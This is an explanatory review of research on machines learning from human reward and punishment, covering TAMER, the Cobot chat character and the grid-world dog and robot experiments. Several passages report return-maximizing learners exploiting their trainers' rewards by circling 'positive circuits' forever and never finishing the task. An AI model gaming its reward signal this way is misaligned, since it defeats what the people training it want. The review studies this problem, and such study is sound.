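# The open problem of learning from human-generated reward

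## What human-generated reward is and what the question asks

In learning from human-generated reward, a person watches a machine act and signals approval or disapproval, and the machine changes its behavior in response. The signals can be key presses, a spoken "good" or "bad", or anything else that software can turn into a number. Researchers have used the method to teach programs to play Tetris and balance a pole, train physical robots, and teach a software character how to behave in a text-based online world. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, but here the rewards come from a person instead of a formula. How best to learn from them has been an explicit research question since about 2009.

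*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes a small experiment that has all the parts of the problem. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, each taught a green simulated robot, "Kermitbot", to find water as fast as possible. About every 0.8 seconds, the robot tries to move one cell up, down, left or right on a grid of 30 cells, staying put if a wall is in the way. The shortest route to the water takes 19 moves. During training, the person cannot steer the robot and has only two keys, one for reward and one for punishment, which the program records as +1 and −1. The experimenters did not tell people these numbers. They said that faster pressing made a stronger signal and that the robot could cope with small delays, but otherwise let the trainers decide how to use the keys. One trainer might reward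 every move she would have made herself, while another might wait and reward heavily at the water.

The cell the robot occupies is its *state*, and each move is an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule for picking an action in each state, which here can be drawn as an arrow in every cell. *Reward* is the number that follows an action, and it includes punishment, which is negative reward. *Human reward* is reward that a person, the *trainer*, gives while watching the robot or program, the *learner*. The robot's task is *episodic* because the round ends when it reaches the water, and it then starts again. A *continuing* task has no such ending, so all later reward counts.

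Most reinforcement learning algorithms try to maximize the *return*, the sum of present and future reward, with later reward usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present move, r₂ the reward for the next one, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the robot has to back out of a dead end. The trainer punishes the first move, which seems to lead away from the water, and rewards the next two, so the rewards are −1, +1, +1 and then zero. With γ = 0 the return is −1. With γ = 0.5 it is −1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, and with γ = 0.9 it is −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71. If the alternative is to bump against a wall for a return of zero, then given the same feedback from the trainer, a learner with γ = 0.5 stays in the dead end and a learner with γ = 0.9 leaves it. The switch comes at about γ = 0.62,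 where γ + γ² reaches 1. A learner with γ at or near 0 is called *myopic*.

### Interactive shaping and its promise

Knox and Stone call this kind of teaching *interactive shaping*. The word comes from animal training, where shaping means rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behavior the trainer wants. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "shaping" often means, more narrowly, adding an extra signal to a reward the programmer has already written. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) states the problem formally. The learner receives a sequence of states and a chance to act in each. It also occasionally receives a positive or negative number that correlates with the trainer's assessment of what it has just done. From this it must find the best policy, as measured by a standard that the trainer understands but the learner cannot measure.

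One expected benefit of the method is that people who cannot program can specify behavior. *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) describes a planned conference demonstration in which visitors could use a handheld remote to teach a simulation of the robot Nexi either to follow a person or to keep away from one. The software is the same in both cases and does not specify which behavior is correct.

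Human-generated reward may also speed up learning. Learners that start from nothing can need hundreds or hundreds of thousands of attempts, and Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, point out that faster computers do not help much when the attempts happen in the physical world. A robot that acts ten times a second needs almost 17 minutes to collect ten thousand samples, whatever its processor, and a car cannot make a thousand attempts at a mountain road. A trainer who can see early that a move is a mistake may spare the learner many of these attempts. However, a learner with no other source of information can be held back by what its trainer fails to convey.

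### The learning objective and the task objective

The designer of such a learner has to pick a *learning objective*, a quantity computed from human reward that the algorithm tries to maximize. People ultimately judge the result by the trainer's *task objective*, here getting to the water quickly, which the learner has no access to. A designer who chooses to maximize the return is therefore guessing what the key presses are for, and the guess can be wrong even if the algorithm maximizes the return perfectly.

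Suppose γ = 0.99 and the trainer gives +1 for each of the 19 moves on the shortest route. The return from the start is about 17.4, and then the episode ends. Suppose the grid also contains a loop, such as a step toward the water and a step back, that earns 0.5 per move on average because the trainer rewards the good step more strongly than she punishes the bad one. Repeating that loop forever gives a return of 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 50. The robot that repeats the loop therefore does almost three times as well on its learning objective as the robot that finds the water, although it is useless by the task objective.

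Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*. They searched for these circuits in the *reward model* of each of 42 trainers in the episodic version of the task, where a reward model is a function fitted to the trainer's signals that predicts the reward for any move in any cell. They found at least one circuit in 35 of the 42 models. A learner that maximized the undiscounted sum of reward under any of those 35 models would never go to the water. In the live training, too, the robots that never got there were the ones whose trainers had given the highest ratio of reward to punishment at that discount factor. Weak optimization does not explain these failures, because the program recalculated the value of all 30 cells about forty times per move and so stayed close to the best possible behavior for its objective.

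Knox and Stone think the designer should fit the algorithm's objective to how people give reward, rather than rely on people learning to give reward the way the algorithm needs. They grant that trainers adapt to the learner and that instructions help, but they think some algorithms may remain incompatible with human training even after practice. Their data lend this some support, because half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward overall still produced a positive circuit. But these trainers were working out their own strategies, so the experiment does not settle how much difference better instructions would make.

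Standard reinforcement learning does not answer the question, because it starts from a fixed reward function that is itself the goal. A programmer who wants a robot out of a maze can assign −1 to every step before the exit, and the robot that escapes fastest gets the highest return. A person's signals arrive late, by at least a reaction time, and they change during training. In 2009, Knox and colleagues gave the example of teaching a dog to touch a colored circle on a wall. The trainer first rewards the dog for approaching the wall, later only for touching it, and later still only for touching it higher up. The signals are also a means of conveying the goal, since nobody in the water experiment wanted a robot that collects key presses. The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, requires reward to depend on the present state and action by a rule that never changes, so Knox and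 colleagues considered it technically incorrect to treat human reward as part of one. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the classical guarantees for adding guidance to a task's own reward cover fixed signals, whereas the feedback in present-day systems shifts while the learner trains.

### The open question

In 2013 Knox and colleagues described their work as progress on "the open question of how best to learn from human-generated reward". They thought it worth answering partly because robots will have plenty of such signals, from smiles and attention as well as key presses. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), Knox defined a solution as a way of mapping human reward to an objective such that maximizing the objective generally leads to the behavior the trainer wants. The mapping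 has to work for the signals people actually give.

One problem, known as *credit assignment*, is working out which action a signal refers to. In the water experiment, the program treated each key press as a response to something that happened between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. A press 0.3 seconds into a new move therefore counts 60 percent toward that move and 40 percent toward the one before. This method accounts for the trainer's reaction time, but not for signals about actions she anticipates. If a robot is walking toward a cliff and the trainer keeps pressing the punishment key, she probably means the step it has not yet taken.

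It is harder to decide what the signal means. Suppose the trainer pressed the reward key eagerly the first few times the robot turned correctly at a certain corner, but now that it has learned the turn, she watches and does nothing. If human reward is a quantity to predict, and silence counts as zero, the prediction for that turn should go down. A learner that tries to maximize the sum of rewards then has less reason to make the turn and may come to prefer a loop elsewhere. If each press is instead evidence about the right action, the early presses still count and the silence adds little. If the trainer is comparing each move with the robot's current behavior, a robot that always turns correctly should get silence. These interpretations lead to different updates from the same event, and the zero alone isn't enough to determine which is right.

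The designer must also decide how far ahead the learner should look. TAMER, Knox and Stone's 2008 framework, is fully myopic. It predicts human reward and picks the action with the highest prediction. A myopic learner is comparatively easy to build, but Knox and colleagues concede that the trainer must micromanage it. If she gives only one reward, at the water, a myopic robot learns about the last move and has no guidance for the other 18. A farsighted robot could in principle work backward from that reward to the whole route, and find a different route if something blocked the first. However, farsightedness also makes positive circuits attractive to the robot.

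Finally, the designer can ask people for something other than reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) surveys five kinds of guidance: evaluative feedback (another name for human reward), preferences between two behaviors, high-level goals, demonstrations that leave out the actions, and the person's attention. These differ in how much information they give the learner and how much work they require of the person. A full *demonstration*, a recording of a person doing the task, shows the learner what to do at every step, but someone has to be able to do the task. People can give useful feedback without that ability, as sports coaches often do with athletes they cannot match. The difference hardly matters on Kermitbot's grid, where anyone can drive the robot to the water with four keys. But when a robot has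 more joints than a simple controller can handle, a person may see at once that a movement is wrong and have no way to show the right one.

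## How people use reward and punishment when they teach

Every method of interpreting human reward relies on assumptions about what trainers mean by it. Since about 2000, researchers have tested these assumptions by giving people a learner to teach and recording what they do.

### Cobot and the simulated kitchen

One of the earliest large records comes from LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users chat, move between rooms and express feelings with typed verbs. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a software character of that name that spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty users. Every few minutes, Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as raising a topic of conversation, introducing two users, starting a word game or keeping quiet. Any user could respond with the verbs "reward" and "punish". The program also counted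 some gestures that users already made to one another, treating a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. It learned from each user separately and combined the results for whoever was in the room, partly to keep a few enthusiasts from deciding everything.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Cobot also answered users who spoke to it, and when someone rewarded an answer, the program wrongly credited the reward to whichever of the nine actions it had taken last. Even so, Cobot learned the preferences of the users who had clear ones, and its behavior changed noticeably when the few who trained it most were present.

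The experiment still looked like a failure by the usual standard of reinforcement learning, because the average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues think the standard is at fault. Users' tastes drifted, and a routine that first amused them could later bore or annoy them. Satisfied users also tended to stop giving either rewards or punishments. Cobot learned the strong preferences of two of its most dedicated trainers, but their feedback still dwindled. A learner that treated the missing rewards as a sign it was doing something wrong would have moved away from what these two had taught it.

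Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) had people teach a program to carry out a cooking task in a simulated kitchen. Knox and Stone found that 69.8 percent of the trainers' signals in that study were positive overall. Even in the first quarter of the session, when the learner was generally at its worst, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals.

Thomaz and Breazeal also found that trainers meant some of their reward as guidance about what to do next, not as feedback on what the learner had just done. If a trainer presses the reward key because she hopes the learner is about to pick up the flour, a learner that treats all reward as feedback will credit whatever it did a moment earlier. The learner did better when Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to recommend actions.

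### The lean toward positive reward

The kitchen result might have been specific to one task, so Knox and Stone checked the records of two of their own earlier experiments. In one, 27 people had taught a program to play Tetris. In the other, 19 people had taught a program to solve "mountain car", a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to get to the top of one. For 45 of the 46 trainers, the total positive reward was larger than the total negative reward, and for the other trainer the two were equal.

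Good performance by the learners does not fully explain why people gave more reward than punishment. Eight of the Tetris trainers had learners that could not clear ten lines a game, and many of these learners averaged less than one line. Those eight people also gave more reward than punishment. Encouragement may be part of the reason, or people may find it easier to respond to a good move than to a bad one. The totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

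All 46 trainers were working with fully myopic learners. When Knox and Stone varied the discount factor in the water-finding experiment, trainers gave a lower ratio of reward to punishment the more farsighted their robot was (rank correlation −0.54). Knox and Stone suspect that trainers were partly reacting to robots that would not go to the water, and at least one trainer described trying to adapt in this way. The lean toward positive reward is strong, but it probably depends on the learner as well as the trainer.

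### Incentive or comment

A designer who knows that people give a lot of reward still doesn't know what they expect the reward to do. Suppose parents give their four-year-old, Eve, a sticker for using the toilet. They may expect her to use the toilet again to get another sticker, because she loves stickers. Or they may expect her to conclude that using the toilet is the right thing to do, because she knows they don't give out stickers without a reason.

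*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) turned these two lines of thought into hypotheses about teaching. The first is that trainers use reward as an *incentive* and expect the learner to maximize its return, as in standard reinforcement learning. The second is that trainers use reward as a *comment* on an action. They expect the learner to take a positive signal to mean that the action matches the behavior they want in that state, and a negative signal to mean that it doesn't.

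Many experiments cannot distinguish a learner that maximizes its return from one that treats rewards as comments on its actions. If the task is to press one lever, both end up pressing the lever that brought reward. They also behave alike if they are fully myopic. They differ when the trainer's rewards contain a positive circuit, a sequence of actions that leads back to its starting point with a net gain in reward. The return-maximizing learner repeats the circuit, while the other gains nothing by repeating it. Trainers should therefore avoid creating such circuits if they intend their rewards as incentives, but have no reason to do so if they intend them as comments.

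The hypotheses also predict different behavior when the reward stops. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, imagine a student called Allen whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing this way. If praise worked like food, he should lose the habit, just as an animal stops using a path that no longer leads to honey. Ho and colleagues argue that Allen has taken the praise as information about the value of clear writing, which he can still use without the mentor. This is a persuasive account of how people might best learn from one another, but experiments are needed to test whether they also teach machines on this assumption.

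### The garden path

The 2015 experiment uses a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left and should follow a path up two tiles and right two tiles to a house. The other four tiles are a garden, which it should stay out of. Thirty-nine Mechanical Turk workers watched all 24 possible moves on the grid in random order and were told that a different dog made each one. After each move, the trainer set a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The experimenters coded the slider's position from −1 to +1.

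Ho and colleagues had picked out one loop in advance. The dog walks up, up and right along the path, then down twice through the garden, and then left to where it started. A trainer who gives +1 for each correct move and −1 for each incorrect one will punish the two downward moves and reward the other four, including the one that leaves the garden. The total is +2, so a dog that wants reward should keep repeating the loop. The real trainers' average total was +1.20, and 36 of the 39 gave the loop more reward than punishment.

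Most of the trainers apparently believed the dog would like the feedback they gave it for going round the loop. When the experimenters asked them whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, about nine in ten said it would. This was to check whether the trainers thought a scolding hurts a dog more than praise pleases it, in which case the loop would not be rewarding overall.

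This result doesn't depend on the general lean toward positive reward, because a loop gives a net positive reward whenever the rewards for its good moves outweigh the punishments for its bad ones. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported that the 936 slider settings in this experiment averaged −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The contrast with Tetris and mountain car may arise because this experiment required each trainer to judge every possible move once, including the bad ones.

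The communication hypothesis did not predict everything either. When Ho and colleagues sorted the trainers by their patterns of feedback in 2015, they found two large groups of 17 people each and five people left over. One group rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the hypothesis says. The other rewarded the dog for being in a permissible place. If the dog stayed on the path but walked away from the house, these trainers still rewarded it. Twelve of the 17 had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so most of them had not misunderstood the goal. Only one person in the whole sample gave feedback in the pattern that suits a reward-maximizing dog. (The 2019 paper sorts the same data with a different measure of similarity and gets groups of 15 and 16.)

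These trainers may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to go to the house. Or they may have assumed that the dog could tell path tiles from garden tiles and would generalize. Either way, their rewards cause problems for both types of learner. A dog that maximizes reward can walk back and forth on the path forever. If the dog instead takes each reward to mean "this was the correct move", it learns that both directions along the path are correct and needs some other clue to reach the door.

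### Teaching one dog over time

Judging isolated moves by 24 different dogs is an odd way to teach, and a trainer who saw one dog exploiting her rewards might quickly change them. In the second 2015 experiment, 37 people therefore each taught one dog over eight "game days", expecting a bonus that depended on how well it did afterwards. But the experimenters had fixed all of the dog's moves in advance so that everyone saw the same thing. The dog improved over the first five days, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked round the loop on day eight. The trainers didn't realize the moves were fixed, and all of them rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback.

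By the last day, the loop's average total had fallen to +0.67, and 24 of the 37 trainers gave it a net reward. Rewards for correct steps had also shrunk as the dog improved, although they stayed positive. Ho and colleagues suggest that some trainers were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards.

If so, the loop might stop yielding a net reward after enough good days. In the 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues gave 41 new trainers a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before it walked round the loop. The average total for the loop was +0.19, too close to zero to call positive. This somewhat weakens the evidence that people use reward and punishment as comments, since trainers who fade their rewards eventually remove the net reward from at least this loop. But they still rewarded correct moves on the path, so other loops could still have a positive total, and a trainer who wanted to remove this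 loop's net reward could have done so at once by punishing the garden moves more heavily.

Another worry was that the slider mixed physical rewards and punishments, which look like incentives, with praise and scolding, which look like comments. Ho and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 80 people. Half could use only physical rewards and punishments, such as a biscuit, a rub, a tap and a shock, and the other half only degrees of praise and scolding. Both groups used feedback in the same way, with 36 of 40 trainers in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group creating at least one positive circuit.

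The last test was the strongest because the learner could take advantage of its trainer. In three experiments with 180 people each, every participant taught one of six programs for ten game days. Four of the programs maximized the return, and two treated feedback as evidence about the behavior the trainer wanted. In all three experiments, people taught every type of program to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the whole task to the two that treated feedback as evidence. The reward-maximizing dogs typically walked around on the path collecting rewards instead of entering the house. Results were similar when the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

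The trainers could see the learner exploiting their rewards and had a bonus at stake, yet they did not cut rewards for path moves any faster when this happened. In one experiment, they gave slightly higher rewards to the learners that could plan ahead, which are the best equipped to exploit them. In general, the better a learner was at maximizing reward, the harder it was to teach.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias toward communication. Another possible reading is that people do mean to offer incentives but are bad at designing them. Few trainers would think to add up the rewards around a loop, and even a trainer who sees the dog dithering on the path may not realize that her own praise is the cause. The last experiments make this reading less likely, but they don't rule it out, because nobody told the trainers how the learner worked. The reading also fits poorly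 with Knox and Stone's finding that trainers of farsighted robots gave a lower ratio of reward to punishment, which suggests that people adapt at least a little. Under either reading, a program that simply tries to maximize these rewards will often learn the wrong thing.

### The same step, judged differently

Both hypotheses leave open whether trainers judge an action by a fixed standard or against what the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by having people judge the same step after different histories.

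Participants had to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing some green ones. The experimenters told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them how such a dog behaves. A bad dog walks straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoids them but takes a detour that begins with a step to the left, and a good dog takes the shortest permitted route. The dog then made three trips. On the first two it behaved as described, and on the third it took the alright route, whichever description the participant had been given. The experiment measured the feedback participants gave for the first step of that third trip, on a scale from −50 to 50.

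| Behavior on the first two trips | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the dog's step to the left when it improved on what the dog had been doing, and to punish it otherwise. An algorithm that assumes a fixed standard would treat this feedback as contradictory, although each trainer may have been consistent. The finding also rules out simple forms of the comment hypothesis, in which a positive signal always means that the action is correct. People rewarded the step to the left even though it is never correct, since a faster permitted route exists.

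MacGlashan and colleagues take this as support for the view that human reward resembles an *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the learner's current policy would do on average. This fits the first row of the table well, but the second less well. A dog that always takes the alright route does no better or worse than usual when it takes it again, so the action's advantage is zero, yet the trainers punished it. If anything, they punished it more than the good dog that got worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps they had lost patience with a dog that kept repeating the same mistake. The study shows that the learner's history can change the sign of the feedback, but a comparison with current behavior does not fully explain the feedback.

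To make such a comparison, trainers need to know roughly how the learner behaves, and they seem to be good at this. In the garden-path experiments with one dog, people rated the dog's ability after every game day, and the average correlation between their ratings and its true probability of a correct move was above 0.9. They were worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before.

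### Fading feedback and silence

Cobot's users and the dog trainers all gave less feedback as training went on. They may have tired, or the learner may have improved, so that there was less to correct and ordinary good behavior no longer seemed worth a reward. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that earlier records of declining feedback fit both explanations. Their own result is harder to explain by fatigue, because a tired trainer might give weaker feedback but has no reason to switch from reward to punishment. Trainers may also be weaning the learner, deliberately withdrawing reward so that it will manage without it. Boredom was also a factor for Cobot's users.

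A designer would like to know which of these is happening, because they call for different responses. Consider again the trainer who stops rewarding a turn that the robot has learned. If she is satisfied or is weaning the robot off reward, it should keep making the turn. If she is tired, it should also keep making the turn, but it shouldn't assume that she approves of anything new it tries. If she is bored with the behavior, as some of Cobot's users became, the robot may need to do something different.

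Silence is the extreme case of fading, and it is by far the most common signal in open-ended interactions. About 95 percent of Cobot's actions drew no reward or punishment. When people in the garden-path experiment had to respond to every move, only 10.5 percent of their responses were at or very near "doing nothing". The two situations differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that much silence comes from people who have an opinion and don't express it, or who weren't paying attention, rather than from people who judged the action neutral.

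A trainer's silence is sometimes feedback. Knox and Stone describe a trainer who rewards every move toward her and withholds reward for all others, so her silence means the move was wrong. When a trainer interrupts only to punish mistakes, silence means the learner is doing fine so far.

Existing programs differ in how they treat silence. In the water-finding experiment, Knox and Stone's program counted it as a reward of zero. In their analysis of mountain car, the program skipped it and learned only from moves that had received a signal. Suppose a trainer gives +1 on five of the robot's first ten visits to a corner and then says nothing for the next forty. If silence counts as zero, the average reward for the turn is 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1 and still falling. If the program skips silence, the average is 1. Counting silence as zero therefore gradually erases a lesson that the trainer considers finished.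 Skipping silence avoids this, but the program then learns nothing from silence that a trainer meant as "no". An algorithm called SABL instead treats silence as evidence whose meaning depends on the trainer.

### How the learner's display changes the feedback

The amount of feedback also depends on what the trainer can see. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 51 people taught a program to play Tetris from home, as often as they liked over seven days. Sixteen saw only the game, 16 also saw a bar graph of how many lines the program had cleared in each game so far, and 19 saw a similar graph of how uncertain the program was about each move.

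Both graphs kept people training for longer. Trainers who saw the performance graph gave 165 percent more feedback than those who saw only the game, and trainers who saw the uncertainty graph gave 390 percent more. But more feedback did not reliably make the programs play better. After training, programs in the performance group cleared an average of 1,242 lines per game, compared with 927 in the group without a graph and only 645 in the uncertainty group, which had received the most feedback. With so few trainers, neither difference from the group without a graph was statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the extra feedback brought no measurable benefit than that it did harm.

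The problem may have been that the program measured uncertainty by how far the present position was from the three most similar positions in which it had already received feedback. Any feedback therefore lowered the uncertainty bar, whether it was right or wrong. Li and colleagues think trainers were trying to lower the bar instead of teaching the game, and cite the management maxim "you get what you measure". Trainers in the uncertainty group did spread their feedback over a wider range of positions, including many that probably taught the program little. Trainers who gave more focused feedback produced better players.

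In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues return to the same trainers and also examine their personalities. Among people who saw the uncertainty graph, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire tended to train programs that played worse, with a correlation of −0.73. This was one of 24 correlations in the analysis, so it may not hold up in another sample.

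In a related experiment, Knox and colleagues made the learner play worse whenever its trainer's feedback became sparse. This also led trainers to give more feedback and produced a worse player. In both experiments, the amount of feedback was a poor measure of how much the trainers had taught.

### Simulated trainers

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat. Isbell and colleagues thought experiments in LambdaMOO were virtually impossible to replicate, since the community would never be in the same state twice. Most experiments on learning from human feedback therefore use a *simulated trainer*, a program that produces the signals according to a rule. Researchers can run it thousands of times, and because they know exactly what it is meant to teach, they can check whether the learner has learned it.

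Tests with simulated trainers can mislead because the rule those trainers follow already assumes how people give reward. In their 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues ran each of six learning programs with 1,000 simulated trainers, using two rules, before testing the programs on people. Under the first rule, the trainer gave a large reward for entering the house by the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backward. All six programs learned the task. Under the second rule, the trainer also rewarded correct moves along the way, and mainly the two programs that treat feedback as evidence succeeded. Real trainers produced results like those of the second rule. A researcher who had used only the first rule would have concluded that all six programs were suitable for people to teach.

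Both rules also stayed the same throughout training. Fixed rules are convenient, but they leave out most of what the experiments with people have found. Human trainers may lower their rewards as the learner improves, punish a step they would have rewarded earlier, stop giving feedback when they are satisfied, or be distracted by a bar graph. Programmers could build any of these habits into a simulated trainer, but they would first have to know how common each one is and how it interacts with the others.

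## Predicting the trainer's reward and choosing the action with the highest prediction

Cobot and the learner in the simulated kitchen both used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to maximize the total human reward they received. Knox and Stone (2008) proposed a simpler framework called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). It predicts how much the trainer would reward each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, without planning for later rewards.

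This approach assumes that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term consequences when she rewards or punishes it. A program that learns checkers from the final result gets no signal until the game ends, and must then work out which of its moves mattered. A person can punish a bad move as soon as she sees it, even if it loses no pieces, because she knows it will cause trouble later. Knox and colleagues use this example to argue that human reward is a judgment of an action's long-term value. If they are right, the learner doesn't need to add up future rewards. It can treat each signal as a label on recent behavior and learn to predict the labels, which is ordinary supervised learning.

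Knox and Stone write H(s, a) for the reward the trainer would give action a in state s, and Ĥ(s, a) for the learner's estimate of it. The learner picks the action with the largest Ĥ(s, a). Errors in the size of the estimates don't change its choices as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in each state in the same order as H.

A learner that ignores future reward is also not drawn to positive circuits, because it never adds up the rewards around a loop. It steps backward only if it predicts more reward for the backward step than for the forward one. It may still step backward, though, if the trainer rewards walking along the path in either direction, as some trainers did with the dog in the garden-path experiment.

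### Credit assignment

To match each signal to an action, TAMER uses a probability distribution over the trainer's delay. The credit for a time step is the probability that she was responding to it:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = time since the step ended to x = time since the step began

Here f is the probability density of the delay. Suppose the delay is spread evenly between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds, as in the water experiment, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. If a reward arrives at 1.0 second, the trainer must be responding to something that happened between 0.60 and 0.85 seconds, a window of 0.25 seconds.

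| Time step | Overlap with the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 40% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 40% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 20% |

The step that began at 0.9 seconds gets no credit, because nobody could have reacted to it in time.

The even spread is convenient, but Knox and colleagues suggest a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then falls slowly, because it resembles the reaction times in a psychology experiment where people searched a display and pressed a button. The choice of distribution hardly matters in slow tasks. The Tetris program, for example, placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each placement separately.

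All of these distributions assign reward only to past actions, although Thomaz and Breazeal's trainers also used it to guide future ones. Fifteen of 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray that the learner was facing but had never touched. Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to divide the credit between past and future actions.

### The reward model and the choice of action

The second part of TAMER fits the reward model. Knox and Stone used a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the situation by a weight and adds up the results. When a reward arrives, the program blends the features of the recent steps in proportion to their credit and compares its prediction for the blend with the actual reward. It then changes the weights to reduce the error:

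new weights = old weights + α × (reward − prediction) × blended features

The step size α controls how much one signal can change the model. The Tetris program describes a placement by how it changes the board, including the heights of the columns and the number of covered holes. If the trainer punishes a placement that leaves a hole, the program lowers the weight on holes and so predicts less reward for leaving a hole on any board. Feedback from a few games can therefore inform predictions across more than 2²⁰⁰ possible boards.

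Knox and colleagues found that the model must include the action. When they predicted reward from the state alone, the program learned almost nothing. They explain that the trainer would then have to rank every state correctly, whereas a model that includes actions only needs her to give the best action in each state the highest predicted reward. They also wanted recent signals to count for more than old ones, since trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. The update above has this effect because every new signal moves the weights by the same fraction of the error. The program makes no update when the trainer is silent, because she may not be paying attention or may have left satisfied.

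The third part chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Reinforcement learning programs usually need to try other actions now and then, in case one of them is better. TAMER mostly leaves this to the trainer. If the model predicts 0.5 for turning left and 0.2 for turning right, the learner keeps turning left until the trainer has punished it enough to bring that prediction below 0.2, then tries turning right. This works less well if there is a good action that the trainer doesn't know about, because she has no reason to push the learner toward it.

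### Tetris and mountain car

Nine people trained the Tetris program. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. They practiced twice, and Knox and Stone reported the third attempt. By the third game, the programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that had learned Tetris without a human trainer.

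| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The trained programs were therefore far ahead at first, but three of the other methods later overtook them by a wide margin. The best of these three eventually cleared almost nine thousand times as many lines as the trained programs.

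Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could make the program any better. But a lack of patience probably doesn't fully explain the low peak. Some of the stronger programs used the same kind of linear model, and Knox and Stone suspect that updating it after every signal with a constant step size limits performance. Another possibility is that the features are good enough to express an excellent policy but not to predict a person's reward.

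Mountain car tests the method on faster decisions, with an action about every 150 milliseconds. Nineteen people each trained three cars for 20 attempts per car, using the first car for practice. Knox and Stone compared the trained cars with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they had tuned to do well over 3 attempts and over 20. On average, the trained cars did better than the 3-attempt version throughout. They also beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts, and the two performed about equally well after that. Cars with the five best trainers always beat both versions, while cars with the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

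In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros*. A TAMER learner trained by one of the researchers took 12 rounds to reach a score of 120 points, while Sarsa took about 500. A more elaborate version of Sarsa took about 50 rounds but went on to score 149 points, which is almost optimal. The trainer was an expert, so ordinary users might take longer.

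### Deep TAMER

These programs relied on features that a programmer chose by hand, such as holes in Tetris. A learner that sees only a screen doesn't have these features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game *Bowling*, using the two most recent screen images (51,200 numbers) as input.

A large network normally needs many more examples than a person can provide. So before the trainers arrived, Warnell and colleagues used screens from random play to teach part of the network to compress the images into 100 numbers. Only a small network, which took these numbers as input, then had to learn from the trainer's signals. The program also stored every signal and kept learning from the stored ones. In a typical 100 frames, it made about four updates from new signals and ten from old ones.

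The trainer's delay could be anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds. Since the game ran at about 20 frames per second, one key press could refer to any of about 76 frames. Deep TAMER does not blend these frames. It learns from each one separately, trying to reduce

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where h is the trainer's signal and w is the frame's credit. Each frame in the window thus gets the full reward as its target, including frames the trainer didn't have in mind. Over the roughly one thousand signals of a training session, an action that merely happened nearby should collect a mixture of rewards and punishments, while the action she meant should collect mostly one or the other.

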